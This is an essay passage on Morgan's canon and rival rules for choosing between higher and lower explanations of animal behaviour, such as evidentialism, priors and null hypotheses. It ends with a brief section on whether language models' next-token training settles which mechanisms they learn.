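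An invented example shows how much prior probabilities matter. Suppose that the prior probability of metacognition is 0.4 for a monkey and 0.001 for a fruit fly, and that each animal then does something three times as probable if it has metacognition as if it doesn't. The probability rises to about 0.67 for the monkey but only to about 0.003 for the fly. The evidence favours metacognition equally strongly in both cases, but it is reasonable to accept the higher explanation for the monkey, at least tentatively, and to reject it for the fly. A psychologist who set both priors at 0.01 because of the canon would get a probability of about 0.03 for each animal, which is far too low for the monkey and too high for the fly.

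A defender could reply that a general rule is meant for cases where psychologists know nothing relevant about the species. The average over all species might then be the best prior available, and if most species lack a given higher process, that average favours the lower explanation. This is fair, but such cases must be rare, because a psychologist who has tested an animal at least knows what kind of animal it is. Researchers also tend to choose dolphins, apes and monkeys for metacognition experiments because these already seem good candidates. An average that includes worms and flies would make the higher explanation seem less probable for them than it is. A doctor would make a similar mistake by applying the disease rate of the whole population to patients who have come in with a rash.

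Lower explanations would also have to be much more probable than their rivals, on average, to justify accepting them by default. If they start out with a probability of 0.6, a psychologist who accepts one whenever the evidence is undecided will be wrong in four cases out of ten. That error rate might be tolerable if crediting an animal with too much were a far worse mistake than crediting it with too little, but then the relative seriousness of the two mistakes would justify the default, rather than the probabilities.

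Fitzpatrick's reply therefore succeeds against a general rule, but defenders of the canon can still appeal to low priors in particular cases. When good evidence about a species supports a low prior for the higher process, a psychologist can reasonably conclude that the process is absent, even if no experiment with that species has separated the two explanations. For example, few people would need an experiment to conclude that fruit flies lack metacognition.

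Morgan's rider about independent evidence lets psychologists use some of what they know about particular animals, but, as Steward quotes it, the evidence must come from "the animal under observation". Suppose researchers showed beyond reasonable doubt that one species of macaque has metacognition, then tested a closely related species and got an inconclusive result. The first finding would be a good reason to expect metacognition in the second species. But the rider, read literally, would not apply, so the canon would still require them to prefer the lower explanation.

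## Whether fear of over-attribution justifies a default

A defender of Morgan's canon can argue that people see minds too readily, without appealing to simplicity or prior probabilities. In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of three moving shapes, and almost all the viewers described it in human terms, such as fighting or chasing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites this study as one reason to worry about research on animals. If people do this with shapes, they presumably do it with chimpanzees too, so it may seem prudent to place the burden of proof on higher explanations.

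### The case for a burden of proof

Karin-D'Arcy (2005), in *The Modern Role of Morgan's Canon in Comparative Psychology*, defends the canon as a correction for folk psychology, our everyday practice of explaining what others do by their beliefs and desires. She thinks people do this automatically, and that the ability evolved because it helped them predict one another, which it could do well enough without giving a true picture of what causes behaviour. Psychologists therefore need the canon, she argues, to "balance the natural human tendency" to see complex mental processes behind what animals do. She adds that few researchers repeat one another's experiments, and that press interest in apes brings pressure from people with less training. Her defence doesn't rely on simplicity, which she thinks scientists struggle to define consistently.

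The standard warning against over-attribution is Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested him with questioners who didn't know the answers or whom he couldn't see. Hans usually failed these tests, because he had been relying on questioners' unintended movements.

Hans's admirers did credit him with too much, but Pfungst discovered this through an experiment in which the two explanations predicted different results. A follower of the Conservative Canon would have reached the correct conclusion sooner, by default, but would have drawn the same conclusion about a horse that could calculate.

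Karin-D'Arcy illustrates the canon with a driver who moves off when the light turns green. The driver may understand that the cross traffic has stopped, may be following a learned rule about traffic lights, or may have learned that waiting makes the drivers behind honk. In such cases, she says, the canon advises us to accept the most general mechanism that could reasonably explain the behaviour, unless further tests rule it out. This is the Conservative Canon, but on whether chimpanzees think about minds, she concludes that nobody can settle the question either way with current methods, which is closer to the Restraining Canon. Her worry about over-attribution supports only the Restraining Canon, because the risk of accepting higher explanations too soon is a reason to wait, which doesn't require accepting a lower one.

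### Correcting one bias with another

Fitzpatrick makes this reply to the Conservative Canon and adds that wrongly denying an animal a capacity is also a mistake. For much of the twentieth century, he says, researchers assumed that conditioning could explain all animal behaviour. They had little direct evidence for this but were anxious to avoid anthropomorphism, the mistake of crediting animals with human traits they lack. Karin-D'Arcy praises the canon for making psychologists "dig deeper", and Fitzpatrick answers that these researchers needed to dig deeper too.

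A default can overcorrect for over-attribution. Suppose, for illustration, that people overrate the evidence for higher explanations by a factor of three. When an observation favours neither explanation, so that the true likelihood ratio is 1, they think it favours the higher one by 3 to 1. If they know about this bias, they can divide by three and get back to 1. The evidence then favours neither explanation, so a psychologist who still accepts the lower one has overcorrected.

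The right correction also depends on who is judging. Dewey, in *Anthropomorphism & Anthropectomy as Friendly Competitors*, agrees with several critics that trained psychologists often lean towards denying human traits to animals. A psychologist who already underrates the evidence for the higher explanation by a factor of three would judge the same evenly balanced observation to be 3 to 1 against it, and dividing by three again would make it 9 to 1. Heider and Simmel's study doesn't show which way psychologists lean, because describing a film is very different from weighing two explanations of an experiment.

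The Restraining Canon avoids the overcorrection in the undecided case, but its followers must still decide how much evidence a higher explanation needs. Some ask for results that no lower process could have produced. Mikhalevich, Powell and Logan (2017), in *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?*, argue that nobody can meet this demand in practice, because a critic can invent a lower explanation for any behaviour. They compare this with Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin's complaint about biologists who replaced each failed story about why a trait evolved with another. They also cite the philosopher Marta Halina, who argues that researchers have tested the mindreading hypothesis well, whereas its critics tend to propose behaviour-reading hypotheses afterwards, without independent evidence.

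The evidence can also favor a lower explanation. Karin-D'Arcy describes a test in which chimpanzees could beg from a person who faced them with closed eyes or from one who had her back to them but looked over her shoulder with open eyes. They preferred the person who faced them, which suggests that they were responding to the direction of the body and not to what the person could see. But Karin-D'Arcy also says that if the chimpanzees had reliably begged from the person who could see them, the experiment could not have shown that they understood seeing, because they might have learned a rule about visible eyes.

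She is right that success would not have settled the question, but it would have been some evidence. Suppose a chimpanzee that understands seeing has a 0.9 probability of begging from the person whose eyes are open, and one that follows a behavioural rule has a probability of 0.5, since we don't know whether its rule concerns eyes or bodies. Failure then favours the behavioural rule by 0.5 to 0.1, or 5 to 1, and success favours understanding by 0.9 to 0.5, or 1.8 to 1. Success is weaker evidence than failure here, but if failing a test makes understanding less probable, passing it must make understanding more probable.

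Sober's remedy for over-attribution, which Fitzpatrick quotes, is "empiricism". Researchers can also try to reduce the bias itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mike Dacey recommends methods used against other implicit biases, such as asking researchers to imagine intelligent behavior in insects, which people rarely see as human. That might make researchers less inclined to judge an animal by how human it looks, and it doesn't commit them to a lower explanation.

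### Why "no higher process" is not a null hypothesis

Psychologists sometimes defend the burden of proof as ordinary statistical practice. In a standard test, the researcher keeps a null hypothesis unless the data would be very improbable if it were true. Andrews and Huss point out in *Assumptions in animal cognition research* that researchers who look for a human property in an animal generally take the null hypothesis to be that the animal lacks it. This makes denying the property look like the neutral starting point.

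Suppose a chimpanzee begs 20 times, each time choosing between two people, only one of whom can see it. A statistical null hypothesis might be that it chooses at random, with a probability of 0.5 for each person. This gives every possible result a definite probability. If the null is true, the probability that the chimpanzee begs 15 or more times from the person who can see it is only about 0.02, so researchers would usually reject the null after such a result.

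They have then shown that something about the two people affected the chimpanzee's choices, but they haven't ruled out association. A chimpanzee that had learned to beg from people with visible eyes might also choose correctly 15 times or more. As with Tony at the new latch, "association" has no definite likelihood until somebody specifies the associations. Association and understanding are both claims about what causes the behaviour, and chance is a third possibility.

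A failure to reject chance does not support the lower explanation either. If the chimpanzee chooses correctly in 12 of 20 trials, we cannot reject chance, because random choice would produce a score at least that high about a quarter of the time. But 12 is also the most probable score for an animal that chooses correctly 60% of the time, whether because of a weak habit or a shaky understanding.

In *Not Null Enough*, Bausman and Halina use the term "pseudo-null" for hypotheses such as association. They argue that the design of an experiment and the mathematics of the test justify treating a statistical null differently from its rival, but that neither justifies doing so for a pseudo-null. They add that even a statistical null often gets little special treatment in practice, since researchers usually take a failure to reject it as a negative result about the hypothesis they were testing. In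 their view, psychologists who appeal to a pseudo-null are valuing simplicity over other virtues of a theory and presenting this preference as good statistical method.

Andrews and Huss (2014) argue in *Anthropomorphism, anthropectomy, and the null hypothesis* that a preference for false negatives (missing a real effect) over false positives (reporting one that isn't there) can't justify guarding more carefully against anthropomorphism than against "anthropectomy", their word for wrongly denying that an animal has a human trait. Scientists generally have this preference, and a defender might appeal to it, but which mistake counts as a false positive depends on the choice of null. Wrongly crediting chimpanzees with an ability is a false positive if the null is that they lack it, but if the null is that they have it, the false positive is wrongly denying it. Andrews and Huss find that the bias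 against attributing human traits, where it occurs, doesn't come from the proper use of the statistical method.

Karin-D'Arcy has a good objection to making human-like minds the null hypothesis. Experiments with apes are few and small, so they will often fail to reject whatever null we choose, and we would then accept anthropomorphism by default. But the same problem arises if the null is that apes lack human-like minds. She proposes starting with the traits shared by a wider group, such as primates or mammals, and requiring proof that any trait is special to humans. If an experiment then finds no difference between humans and apes, she would conclude that the humans are acting like apes. This approach has the merit of applying to humans too, but we first need to know which traits the wider group shares, and researchers often disagree about that.

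Mikhalevich and colleagues would keep a null hypothesis but choose the one with the best evidence, including evidence from evolution, ecology and neuroscience. They note that in studies of large-scale evolution, the null has for decades been a model with many causes, which researchers test against models with one or a few, so a null needn't be simple. But the best-supported hypothesis about a chimpanzee's mind may still give no definite probabilities, so it can't serve as a statistical null either. Mikhalevich and colleagues also describe their null as a prior probability, which makes more sense of the proposal. A prior lets researchers use what they already know without requiring them to accept one hypothesis until someone refutes it.

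### An inflated picture of human thought

Guarding against over-attribution can also distract psychologists from a mistake about humans. In *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum*, Buckner argues that sceptics about animal minds often base the standard for a mental ability on what they imagine humans do, a standard that humans rarely meet either. He calls this "anthropofabulation", because it combines a human-centred standard with a false story about ourselves.

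Buckner's main example is theory of mind, or mindreading. Sceptics such as Daniel Povinelli reserve the term for the ability to reason about mental states across very different situations. But Buckner reports that Povinelli has conceded that people don't use this ability in most everyday dealings with one another. Similarly, some sceptics say an animal has episodic memory, the memory of particular past events, only if it consciously replays those events. But human memory is largely a reconstruction, and people sometimes report remembering things that never happened.

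The comparisons can be unfair in other ways. Buckner cites a review by Christophe Boesch that found nearly every comparative experiment on theory of mind gave humans some advantage. For example, experimenters compared captive chimpanzees with free-living humans, or tested the humans, but not the apes, with members of their own species and with their parents nearby.

Buckner's remedy is the philosopher David Hume's principle that if humans and animals share a mental operation, we should explain it the same way in both. In practice, Buckner wants psychologists to be as sceptical about humans as about animals, and to treat people's reports about their own thinking as evidence that may mislead.

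Karin-D'Arcy partly does this when she discusses a 1997 counterpart to the dolphin experiment, in which Smith and colleagues had humans and two monkeys judge whether patterns on a screen were dense or sparse. Both species opted out of trials in similar ways, and the humans said they did so because they were uncertain. Smith argued that explaining the same pattern of results differently in the two species was unparsimonious. Karin-D'Arcy suggests that association might explain the results in both, and that the humans might have attributed their choices to uncertainty only afterwards. Buckner could accept that, provided nobody then says the monkeys failed a test of metacognition that the humans passed.

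Buckner points out that someone could hold an inflated idea of an ability and also credit animals with it on weak evidence, so his argument doesn't show that people judge animals too harshly overall. But Morgan's canon doesn't protect against anthropofabulation, which is judging animals against an inflated idea of human ability. The canon is a rule for choosing between explanations, and it doesn't define what an animal must do to count as having theory of mind. Part of the dispute is about that definition. A sceptic may reasonably study the most demanding form of the ability, but chimpanzees that lack it could still have the more limited form that other researchers claim to have found.

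### Two alleged harms

Fitzpatrick also argues that defaults have damaged research. He says that comparative psychologists have been uncritical about associative learning because it is their default, and have assumed that it is widespread, can explain a great range of complex behaviour, and requires little cognitive sophistication. If Randy Gallistel is right that the traditional models fail even for the standard conditioning experiments, psychologists have spent decades ruling out a rival explanation that was weaker than they thought.

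This seems plausible as a description of debates about clever animals, where a critic can often mention association without giving a model of it. It is less convincing as a history of the whole field. Gallistel's criticism is itself scrutiny, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes associative models that can now capture some standard examples of cognition, so researchers evidently continued to develop them. Even where psychologists did neglect the question, the canon may not have been the cause. Conditioning experiments also benefited from the prestige of behaviourism, and researchers can become complacent about any theory that seems to work.

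Fitzpatrick's other example is the honeybee dance. Karl von Frisch proposed that returning foragers communicate the location and quality of food to other bees through the dance. He needed decades to establish this, and throughout that time a lower explanation was available, that the other bees merely follow the scent the foragers bring back. Fitzpatrick suspects that the dance language might have gone undiscovered if von Frisch had accepted the lowest explanation available when he started.

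The example shows that a true higher explanation can lack decisive evidence for a very long time. Anyone who accepted the scent explanation by default in those years was wrong about the bees. But it is only a guess that following the canon would have made von Frisch give up. Karin-D'Arcy says the canon doesn't limit the observations scientists make or the questions they ask, and von Frisch could have provisionally accepted the scent explanation and kept testing it. We also can't tell from one success how many researchers spent decades on a bold idea that turned out to be false.

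Still, what scientists accept affects what they work on. A researcher who believes that scent explains everything has less reason to spend years watching bees dance, and may find it harder to persuade others to pay for it. The example therefore gives some support to Fitzpatrick's charge against the Conservative Canon. It counts much less against the Restraining Canon, which would only have required von Frisch to wait for good evidence before endorsing the dance language.

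### When one mistake costs more

The best argument for treating the two mistakes differently is about action, the third of Royall's questions. We often have to act before the evidence is conclusive, and one mistake may do more harm than the other. Philosophers call this problem inductive risk.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch applied this idea to animal welfare in 2018. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he proposed that a welfare scientist advising on a policy should accept that a species has a particular mental state if and only if accepting it has better expected consequences for welfare than not accepting it. The standard of evidence therefore depends on the policy.

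We can put this as a simple rule. Let p be the probability that an animal has some capacity, C the cost of wrongly crediting the animal with it, and D the cost of wrongly denying it. If being right costs nothing, we should act as though the animal has the capacity when:

p × D > (1 − p) × C

This holds when p is greater than C / (C + D). The table applies the rule to two decisions, with invented costs.

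| Decision | Cost of wrongly crediting (C) | Cost of wrongly denying (D) | Act as though the animal has the capacity if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a solitary chimpanzee company, in case it can be lonely | 1 | 9 | 0.1 |
| Rely on a dog at a busy road, in case it understands traffic | 9 | 1 | 0.9 |

If we give the chimpanzee company and it can't be lonely, we may waste some money, but if it can be lonely and we leave it alone, it may suffer for years. If we wrongly assume that the dog at the road understands traffic, someone could be killed, but if we wrongly assume that it doesn't, we only take some extra care. Suppose p, the probability that the animal has the capacity, is 0.4 in both cases. We should then give the chimpanzee company and not rely on the dog, even though the evidence for each capacity is equally good.

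In December 2013, lawyers and scientists petitioned a New York court on behalf of Tommy, a chimpanzee living alone in a dark shed. They argued that solitary confinement harms chimpanzees because of their cognitive abilities. A judge who followed Morgan's canon would have demanded more evidence for those abilities in a case where wrongly denying them might do the most harm.

People can accept Birch's reasoning and still disagree about how much evidence to require. In 2017, he proposed that one credible indicator of sentience, in at least one species of an order (a group such as the primates), should be enough to protect the whole order. Michael Woodruff thought this standard too weak and wanted many more independent indicators. Rachael Brown thought it too demanding when no single indicator is statistically significant but several weak lines of evidence agree.

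A defender of the canon could apply the same reasoning to publication. A false report of a talking ape may spread through the press and be hard to correct, while a false report that apes lack some ability may attract little notice. If so, a journal might reasonably demand more evidence for the first report than for the second. But this depends on how readers react, and could change if governments begin to use reports that apes lack an ability to decide how people may treat apes. A writer, unlike the person at the road, can also report that the question is still open.

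### Letting the biases compete

Dewey draws a different lesson from psychologists' opposing biases. She argues that an individual psychologist has no good reason to prefer a principle that favours similarities between humans and animals over one that favours differences, but that the research community benefits from having people on both sides. She borrows this distinction from the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who argued in 1990 that what is rational for a single scientist may differ from what is best for science.

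On her view, a divided community investigates more hypotheses than a united one, because researchers work hardest on the hypotheses they find plausible and on finding faults in the ones they don't. So a psychologist who suspects that chimpanzees understand minds should try to show it, and one who suspects that they only read behaviour should look for a lower explanation of each new result. The community can find out which of them is right even if nobody in it is neutral.

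Dewey supports this with a computer simulation that Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon published in 2009. Simulated scientists searched for important truths, some by trying new approaches and others by following approaches already tried. Groups that contained both kinds did best, and the exact mix made little difference. Dewey admits that comparative psychologists don't divide this way. The simulation is better evidence for having different research strategies than for having opposite prejudices about animals.

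She also thinks rivalry has driven progress in the mindreading debate, where each side has had to answer the other's experiments. But Buckner observes that after three decades, the controversy over animal theory of mind had only deepened as results accumulated. Competition has probably improved the experiments, since critics kept finding explanations that the original researchers had missed. It has done less to produce agreement, perhaps because the two sides also disagree about what would count as theory of mind.

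Dewey likens comparative psychology to a court where the prosecution and defence each make the strongest case they can. A court also has a judge or jury to decide between them, and a criminal court presumes innocence because we think convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. The field has no separate jury, so the competing researchers and their colleagues must also judge the results. Dewey accepts that they should sometimes be agnostic when they reflect on the evidence. A psychologist can therefore have good reason to spend years defending a hunch about chimpanzees without yet having good reason to believe it.

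## Fitzpatrick's replacement rule and its critics

In 2008, Fitzpatrick published evidentialism, a rule about when to endorse an explanation of an animal's behaviour. Suppose one explanation appeals to a cognitive process X, and another to a different process Y. Under the rule, nobody should endorse the explanation by X if the available evidence "gives us no reason to prefer it" to the explanation by Y, whichever process is higher. Steward presents this as one application of a rule for all of science, that nobody should endorse a theory without some evidence for preferring it to its rivals.

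### What the rule forbids

Evidentialism limits which explanations psychologists may endorse, but never requires them to accept one. If the evidence favours neither of two explanations, they may not endorse either and must suspend judgement. For example, the passer-by who saw Tony open the gate once should say that he doesn't know how Tony learned to do it. Steward adds that the passer-by might then try harder to find out.

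The rule lets psychologists investigate any hypothesis. Fitzpatrick's 2008 article criticised the "scaling up strategy", in which the working hypothesis is always the least sophisticated explanation that fits the data. An Evidentialist can start with a bold hypothesis, as von Frisch did with the honeybee dance, but can't endorse it until there is evidence for preferring it.

Fitzpatrick counts as evidence any information that bears on a psychological hypothesis, including facts about an animal's nervous system, way of life and close relatives. If only the behaviour in question counted, Evidentialists would often have to suspend judgement about claims that hardly anyone believes. Steward gives the example of an ant colony under attack. When the soldiers can't drive off the attacker, workers carry the larvae to a safer place. Biologists have studied in detail how chemical signals guide this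 behaviour, but someone might suggest that the workers act out of love for the colony. The question is how anyone could reject that suggestion without Morgan's canon.

Steward answers that we would expect an animal that loved the larvae to be distressed when they died, to comfort and touch them, and to respond to threats more flexibly than ants can. Neuroscientists might also find that ants lack the brain structures that emotion requires. If nobody could offer any such reason to deny that ants love the larvae, Steward would remain agnostic.

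Her answer fits her account of "higher" and "lower". She suggests that a process is lower if attributing it to an animal commits us to attributing fewer other abilities, and if it is less flexible and more confined to one kind of task. A higher explanation therefore tends to predict more about the rest of the animal's life, so observers have more chances to find it false. This is a good reason to think psychologists can reject extravagant explanations without a special rule against them.

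### One experiment and three possible results

Heyes (2012), in *Simple minds*, discusses an experiment whose two explanations are harder to separate. Horner and colleagues let six female chimpanzees choose between tokens of two colours. One colour earned a slice of banana each for the chooser and a partner in the next enclosure, while the other earned food only for the chooser. The chimpanzees chose the colour that fed both animals significantly more often, but chose at random when there was no partner. Horner and colleagues took this as evidence that chimpanzees are sensitive to the needs of others.

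Heyes offers an associative explanation. The experimenters had wrapped the banana in paper that rustled loudly, so that the chooser could hear her partner being fed. The chooser also heard this sound just before each of her own mouthfuls, and might have come to like it, as Pavlov's dogs came to like the sound of a bell. Choosing the colour that fed both animals produced the sound twice. Without a partner, there was no second rustle, so this explanation also predicts the random choices.

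An experimenter could test the two explanations by leaving the neighbouring enclosure empty and playing a recording of rustling paper whenever the chimpanzee chose one of the colours. If she came to prefer that colour, the result would favour Heyes's explanation. If she clearly didn't, the result would favour the explanation that she was concerned for her partner, provided the recording sounded real. A slight preference might favour neither. The table shows what each rule would then allow.

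| Evidence favours | Conservative Canon | Restraining Canon | Evidentialism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association (lower) | Accept association | May accept association | May accept association |
| Concern (higher) | May accept concern | May accept concern only after ruling out association | May accept concern |
| Neither | Accept association | Must not accept concern | Must not accept either |

Evidentialism and the Conservative Canon give different verdicts only in the last row, if we read the canon charitably.

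Under the Restraining Canon, anyone who credits chimpanzees with concern must first rule out association, but a psychologist who says that the rustling explains everything need not rule out concern. Evidentialism instead requires both to give evidence for the explanation they prefer. Heyes meets this requirement, because she says only that association could explain the result and that Horner and colleagues should have considered it.

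Evidentialism also sets a lower standard for accepting an explanation that appeals to higher processes than the strictest form of the Restraining Canon, which requires data that no lower process could have produced. Fitzpatrick attributes this requirement to Povinelli and Vonk, among others, and replies that scientists can usually show only that the alternatives are less plausible.

### Favoured by the evidence, or more probable?

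The law of likelihood ranks two explanations on a given piece of evidence, but it doesn't determine what to believe. Evidentialism concerns which explanations to endorse, so it must depend on more than that ranking. Suppose, as before, that a fruit fly's behaviour is three times as probable with metacognition as without it. The behaviour then favours metacognition under the law of likelihood. If that were enough to count as a "reason to prefer" an explanation, an Evidentialist could endorse metacognition in fruit flies.

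Fitzpatrick can avoid this result because the fly's tiny brain is evidence too. A Bayesian would use that fact to help set the prior probability, so Evidentialism brings back something like priors, though without requiring anyone to put numbers on them. A likelihoodist could instead treat the brain as a second observation. Suppose a brain this small favours the absence of metacognition by 1,000 to 1. If the two observations are independent, together they favour its absence by about 333 to 1. But to decide how probable metacognition is, we would still need a view of how probable it was before anyone looked at the fly's brain or behaviour, and Evidentialism has no method for arriving at one.

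Steward seems to confuse what the evidence favours with what is more probable when she applies the rule to infant rats. Rat pups make ultrasonic sounds when taken from the nest, which some researchers had interpreted as cries of distress. In 2000, Blumberg and colleagues argued that the sounds are a by-product of pups squeezing their abdomens to push blood back to the heart. Extreme cold and the drug clonidine both slow the heart and make pups produce ultrasound. The experimenters gave pups clonidine and found that more blood returned to the heart as the pups made the sound. They took this as strong, direct support for their explanation.

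Steward accepts that the result makes the by-product explanation somewhat more probable. She also says we are still "entirely in the dark" about which explanation is better. But if the result made the by-product explanation more probable without making the distress explanation more probable, it favours the by-product explanation at least a little.

She is right that the by-product explanation may still be less probable than the distress explanation. If distress was four times as probable before the result, and the result is twice as probable on the by-product explanation, distress is still twice as probable after it. Evidentialism therefore works only if "reason to prefer" means the balance of all the relevant evidence, including what we know about why other infant animals cry. Otherwise it would allow psychologists to endorse explanations that are probably false.

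Sober's remedy, empiricism, is for the psychologist to collect more data on the rats. For example, she could check whether pups also make the sounds when she moves them somewhere as warm as the nest and their hearts don't slow. Under evidentialism, she also shouldn't endorse either explanation in the meantime unless the evidence she already has favours it.

### Objections to the rule

Not everyone follows Evidentialism, even though it may seem too obvious to guide anyone. Wasserman and Zentall's version of the canon tells psychologists to do what Evidentialism forbids. Steward says it just seems obvious to her that Evidentialism is safer than the canon, and she finds it more interesting to ask why the canon has lasted so long. She suspects the reasons are mainly historical. The canon helped psychologists move away from anecdotes and introspection and establish their subject as a proper science,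 so giving it up may feel like a step backwards.

It is harder to say what an Evidentialist should do about invented rivals. Curry (2023), in *Morgan's Quaker gun and the species of belief*, accepts that psychologists could give a behaviourist interpretation of any observable behaviour, though some would be obviously contrived. Halina (2015), in *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology*, uses the term "methodological sceptics" for people who don't accept positive results in mindreading experiments as good evidence that animals read minds. If a sceptic could block an explanation just by inventing another that fits the data, nobody could endorse any explanation. Critics of the lower explanation could invent rivals too, as with the loving ants.

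Fitzpatrick answers that psychologists should weigh how plausible the rival explanations are, and needn't eliminate them all. A rival tailored to the data may fit the animal's behaviour perfectly, so the behaviour alone gives no reason to reject it. The psychologist then has to ask whether the animal had any chance to learn the rule the sceptic proposes, or whether the rule predicts anything new. This is another reason for Evidentialists to count other things besides the behaviour as evidence.

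Fitzpatrick doesn't say how much better supported than its rivals an explanation must be before we endorse it. Suppose that, on all the evidence, three explanations have probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. We have a reason to prefer the first to each of the others, but it is probably false. The rule as worded allows us to endorse it anyway, so a sensible Evidentialist would also require an explanation to be probable enough. How probable may depend on how bad it would be to be wrong. Two psychologists could therefore follow the rule, agree about all the evidence, and still disagree about whether to endorse the explanation that chimpanzees are concerned for others.

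Evidentialism also does little about bias. A psychologist who overrates the evidence for higher explanations will endorse them and think she is following the rule. Curry argues that the canon's critics underestimate this problem, because people are far more inclined to see human-like minds in animals than to miss them. He cites research by Deborah Kelemen and colleagues, who found that long education reduces people's tendency to explain nature by purposes it doesn't have, but that specialising in science doesn't reduce it further. This is better evidence about scientists than Heider and Simmel's film, but seeing purposes in nature is a different error from overrating the evidence of an experiment with chimpanzees.

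Steward agrees that people probably have this bias, but thinks it is enough to remind psychologists to look for other explanations and for evidence to decide between them. She worries more about a bias that a whole discipline adopts, since colleagues may then discourage the experiments that could correct it, or be unduly suspicious of their results. She also suggests that people who farm animals or experiment on them have an interest in believing that animals lack minds. These are reasons not to build a preference for lower explanations into the rules, but they don't show that a reminder will correct a bias towards higher ones. Evidentialists would still need separate precautions, such as having people who don't know the hypothesis score the animals' behaviour.

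### Deadlocked juries

Starzak (2017), in *Interpretations without justification*, reaches a conclusion close to Fitzpatrick's by a more general argument. A defender of the canon must say what makes a process higher or lower, and then justify a general preference for lower ones. Starzak argues that no account of the psychological scale makes such a preference justifiable. He recommends relying on principles that other sciences use, such as evidential support and explanatory power. Explanatory power could raise the same difficulty as simplicity, since someone could ask why explaining more should make an explanation more likely to be true. Fitzpatrick's rule avoids this question because it mentions only evidence.

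Mercado (2016), in a commentary on Starzak's *Interpretations without justification*, compares the canon to a claim that ugly people are better than beautiful ones, which is unjustified whatever the standard of beauty. But he objects that Starzak's empiricist alternative would rarely justify choosing one explanation of animal behavior over another. Watching animals in the wild, he argues, seldom forces any conclusion about their mental processes, and most experiments fit several explanations equally well.

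If the evidence is balanced, deadlock is the correct result, and a rule that produces a verdict anyway is no improvement. Steward also doubts that the evidence is often balanced. She thinks there might be few or no ties if psychologists counted everything relevant. Mercado may find more ties because he is thinking of behavioural evidence from observations and experiments, while she also includes neuroscience and general facts about a species. Evidentialism and the Conservative Canon give different verdicts only when there is a tie, so they will seldom disagree if ties are as rare as Steward thinks. The choice between them matters more if Mercado is at least partly right, or if psychologists appeal to the canon before they have considered all the evidence.

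Mercado adds that unsound principles can still help a science advance. The anecdotal method of Darwin and Romanes, which psychologists now reject, helped provoke the experiments of Morgan and Edward Thorndike. Mercado thinks it is hard to tell whether the canon has helped or harmed research. This is a fair reply to critics who are sure it has done harm, but it is not a reason to believe the explanations the canon favours.

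### What might be left of the canon

*Morgan's Canon Revisited* (Allen-Hermanson, 2005) concludes that the canon offers nothing useful to the study of animal minds, either in its original form or in several recent reinterpretations. Steward lists it among the notable critiques, along with Martin Montminy's *What use is Morgan's Canon?* from the same year. But she disagrees with Allen-Hermanson's remark that the canon can coherently be extended to prefer non-mental explanations to mental ones. A physiologist can always explain a person's movements as she leaves for work in terms of her nerves and muscles, without mentioning that she wants to earn money. Steward argues that if the availability of such an explanation ruled out the mental one, the extended canon might put an end to psychology.

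Curry thinks a much weaker canon is worth keeping, and compares it to a Quaker gun, a log that soldiers set up to look like a cannon so that the enemy would hesitate. Morgan believed that psychologists had to study their own minds first and then ask whether the same processes would make sense of an animal's behaviour, so the first explanation to occur to them would always be a human-like one. On Curry's reading, the canon only forbids them from accepting this explanation before they have properly considered other fair interpretations.

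Curry admits that Morgan used the canon more forcefully. Romanes had claimed that dogs have a general idea of what is good to eat, apart from any particular food. Morgan answered that a dog need only recognise particular things as good to eat, and he chose this lower interpretation because he knew of no independent evidence for the more abstract ability. Curry blames this use of the canon on Morgan's assumption that all minds fit on one scale with human reason at the top, which made a lower explanation the only alternative to a human-like one. Curry would keep the instruction to think twice but drop the scale, because an animal's mind may be sophisticated without being human-like.

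Curry's example of the canon working well is the piping plover, which pretends to have a broken wing in what looks like deliberate deception. According to Curry, close observation showed that plovers do this automatically whenever a predator comes near the nest, even if there are no eggs or young to protect. That is some evidence that they aren't acting on a plan to save their young, and an Evidentialist would accept the lower explanation for the same reason. Curry's canon is useful here because it prompts someone to go and look. It could also work in the opposite direction. If a psychologist's training makes association her default explanation, she should think twice about that too.

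Heyes gives associative learning a more definite role. She calls the failure to consider it "association-blindness", and the assumption that it is better than other explanations "simple-mindedness". To show that it deserves consideration, she cites a survey by the psychologist Euan MacPhail, who found evidence of associative learning in mammals, birds, reptiles, amphibians and fish. He used demanding tests, such as looking for blocking, in which an animal that has already learned that a light signals a shock learns less than it otherwise would about a noise that then accompanies the light. Other researchers have since found blocking in insects, molluscs and flatworms. Heyes also describes evidence that associative learning contributes to how well people do on intelligence tests.

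Evidentialism already tells researchers to test association in species known to learn that way, because it is then a serious rival explanation. These findings therefore don't favor the more cautious canon, which applies only to those species. Nor do they make association the default explanation when nobody has tested it. We know that chimpanzees can learn by association, but not that Horner's chimpanzees had come to like the sound of rustling paper. Heyes doesn't treat association as the default either, and asks researchers to spell out both explanations in enough detail to predict different results, and then to test them.

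## What "lower" and "simpler" mean for a language model

A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers, called weights, trained to predict text. Engineers split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes in a stretch of text and gives each possible next token a probability. A training program adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable, and repeats this over a vast amount of human writing. Companies that make chatbots also train the network to give answers that people prefer.

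A language model is trained to predict the next token, but this objective doesn't determine which mechanisms the network learns. Suppose a text reads "27 + 48 =" and the network gives 75 the highest probability. It may have stored this sum from its training text, or it may have learned a procedure for adding. Training reinforces whichever mechanism gives the right token, just as getting out into the road rewarded Tony whether or not he understood the latch. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) point out that next-token prediction includes many tasks, such as arithmetic when the text is a sum and logic when it is a syllogism. A model that only predicts the next token may therefore still be able to add.

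People confused the training objective with the mechanism early in the debate over chatbots. In 2022, Murray Shanahan claimed that someone who asks a model for the capital of the Netherlands is really asking which word is likely to come next, given the statistics of the training text. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, accepted that prediction was the objective, but cited studies of networks that grouped words into phrases and represented relations between meanings without being explicitly trained to. They did not claim that this amounts to understanding.

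### Dennett's rule

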